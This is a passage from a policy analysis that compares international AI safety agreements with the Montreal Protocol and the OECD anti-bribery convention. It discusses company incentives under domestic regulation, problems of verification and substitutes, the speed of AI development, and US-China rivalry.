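In both cases, American companies had a practical reason to want a treaty because a rule already bound them or soon might. The payoffs from the first section show how such a rule can sway even an insincere company. Suppose the company gets 2 points when everyone races but values a joint slowdown at only 1.5. It will quietly oppose a treaty, whatever it says in public. But if its own government makes it slow down while foreign rivals race, it gets only 1 point. A treaty would raise that to 1.5, so the company now has a reason to lobby for one.

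Repealing the home rule would be even better for the company, because it would get its 2 points back, so it will work for a treaty only if it doubts that it can get rid of the rule. Steed and Fay had that doubt in 1986, when they thought strict regulation was coming anyway. In the early 1980s, by contrast, the CFC producers had little reason to want a treaty because nobody was about to restrict them further.

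These two cases can't show how often the method works, because both ended in treaties. Other national rules may have cost companies business without leading to any international agreement. The ozone hole also appeared just before the industry changed its position, so the threat of regulation can't fully explain the change.

No federal law on frontier safety is in force, so American AI companies are closer to the position of the CFC producers in the early 1980s than in 1986. That would change if Congress imposed the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants. Even Meta, which has not promised to slow down, would then gain if Chinese developers had to wait too. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, proposed a similar sequence, with national moratoria on advanced AI becoming the basis for a treaty.

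### How AI differs

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the Montreal Protocol to AI and lists three conditions that helped the treaty succeed: a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and financial arrangements to address unequal costs. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), AI lacks the first because countries do not agree on its risks. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol six months before the decisive report on ozone loss, so full agreement may not be necessary. A visible shock may be enough to start negotiations, though the attack on Hugging Face did not persuade Washington to slow down.

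The lack of a substitute is a bigger problem. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell a more expensive substitute. An AI company that stopped training more powerful models could keep selling its existing ones, but would have no new product whose market depended on the ban. The nearest equivalent to DuPont would be a developer that could meet a safety standard sooner than its rivals. That developer would gain if the standard became compulsory, so governments would have to check that the standard reduced the danger and not just the competition.

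AI is also moving much faster. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol, and 20 between the American bribery law and the OECD convention. Governments had time to start with a weak ozone treaty and strengthen it three years later. If Amodei is right about the coming year, they might not have time to strengthen a weak AI treaty.

Violations of AI limits would be harder to detect than violations of CFC limits. Only five American companies made CFCs, and Rabin expected EPA to enforce a limit mainly by checking their sales records. Sales records would also help inspectors find AI chips, but not better algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a national regulator has authority over companies inside its borders but little reach beyond them. A domestic law alone therefore does not give it the means to check a foreign developer.

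Bribery is also easy to hide, yet the convention works to some extent because prosecutors can punish a company years later. The threat of a fine years later might deter an AI company from secretly breaking a limit, but the fine would be little use if the company had already lost control of a dangerous system.

The rivalry between the United States and China may be the most important difference between AI and CFCs. No country expected CFCs to give it a military advantage, and the Soviet Union joined the Montreal Protocol. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Access to advanced chips could give China a similar reason to join an AI agreement, if the United States were willing to offer it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons from international security agreements, which are probably a better guide to bargaining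 between rival powers than the Montreal Protocol is.

The same rivalry makes it easier for companies to attack a restriction at home. Exporters who wanted to weaken the bribery law could say only that they were losing contracts. An AI company could say that the law was helping China win, which the officials who refused to pause in 2026 already believe. A strict American law might therefore lead companies to lobby for its repeal instead of for a treaty, unless Congress made clear that it would keep the law during negotiations.
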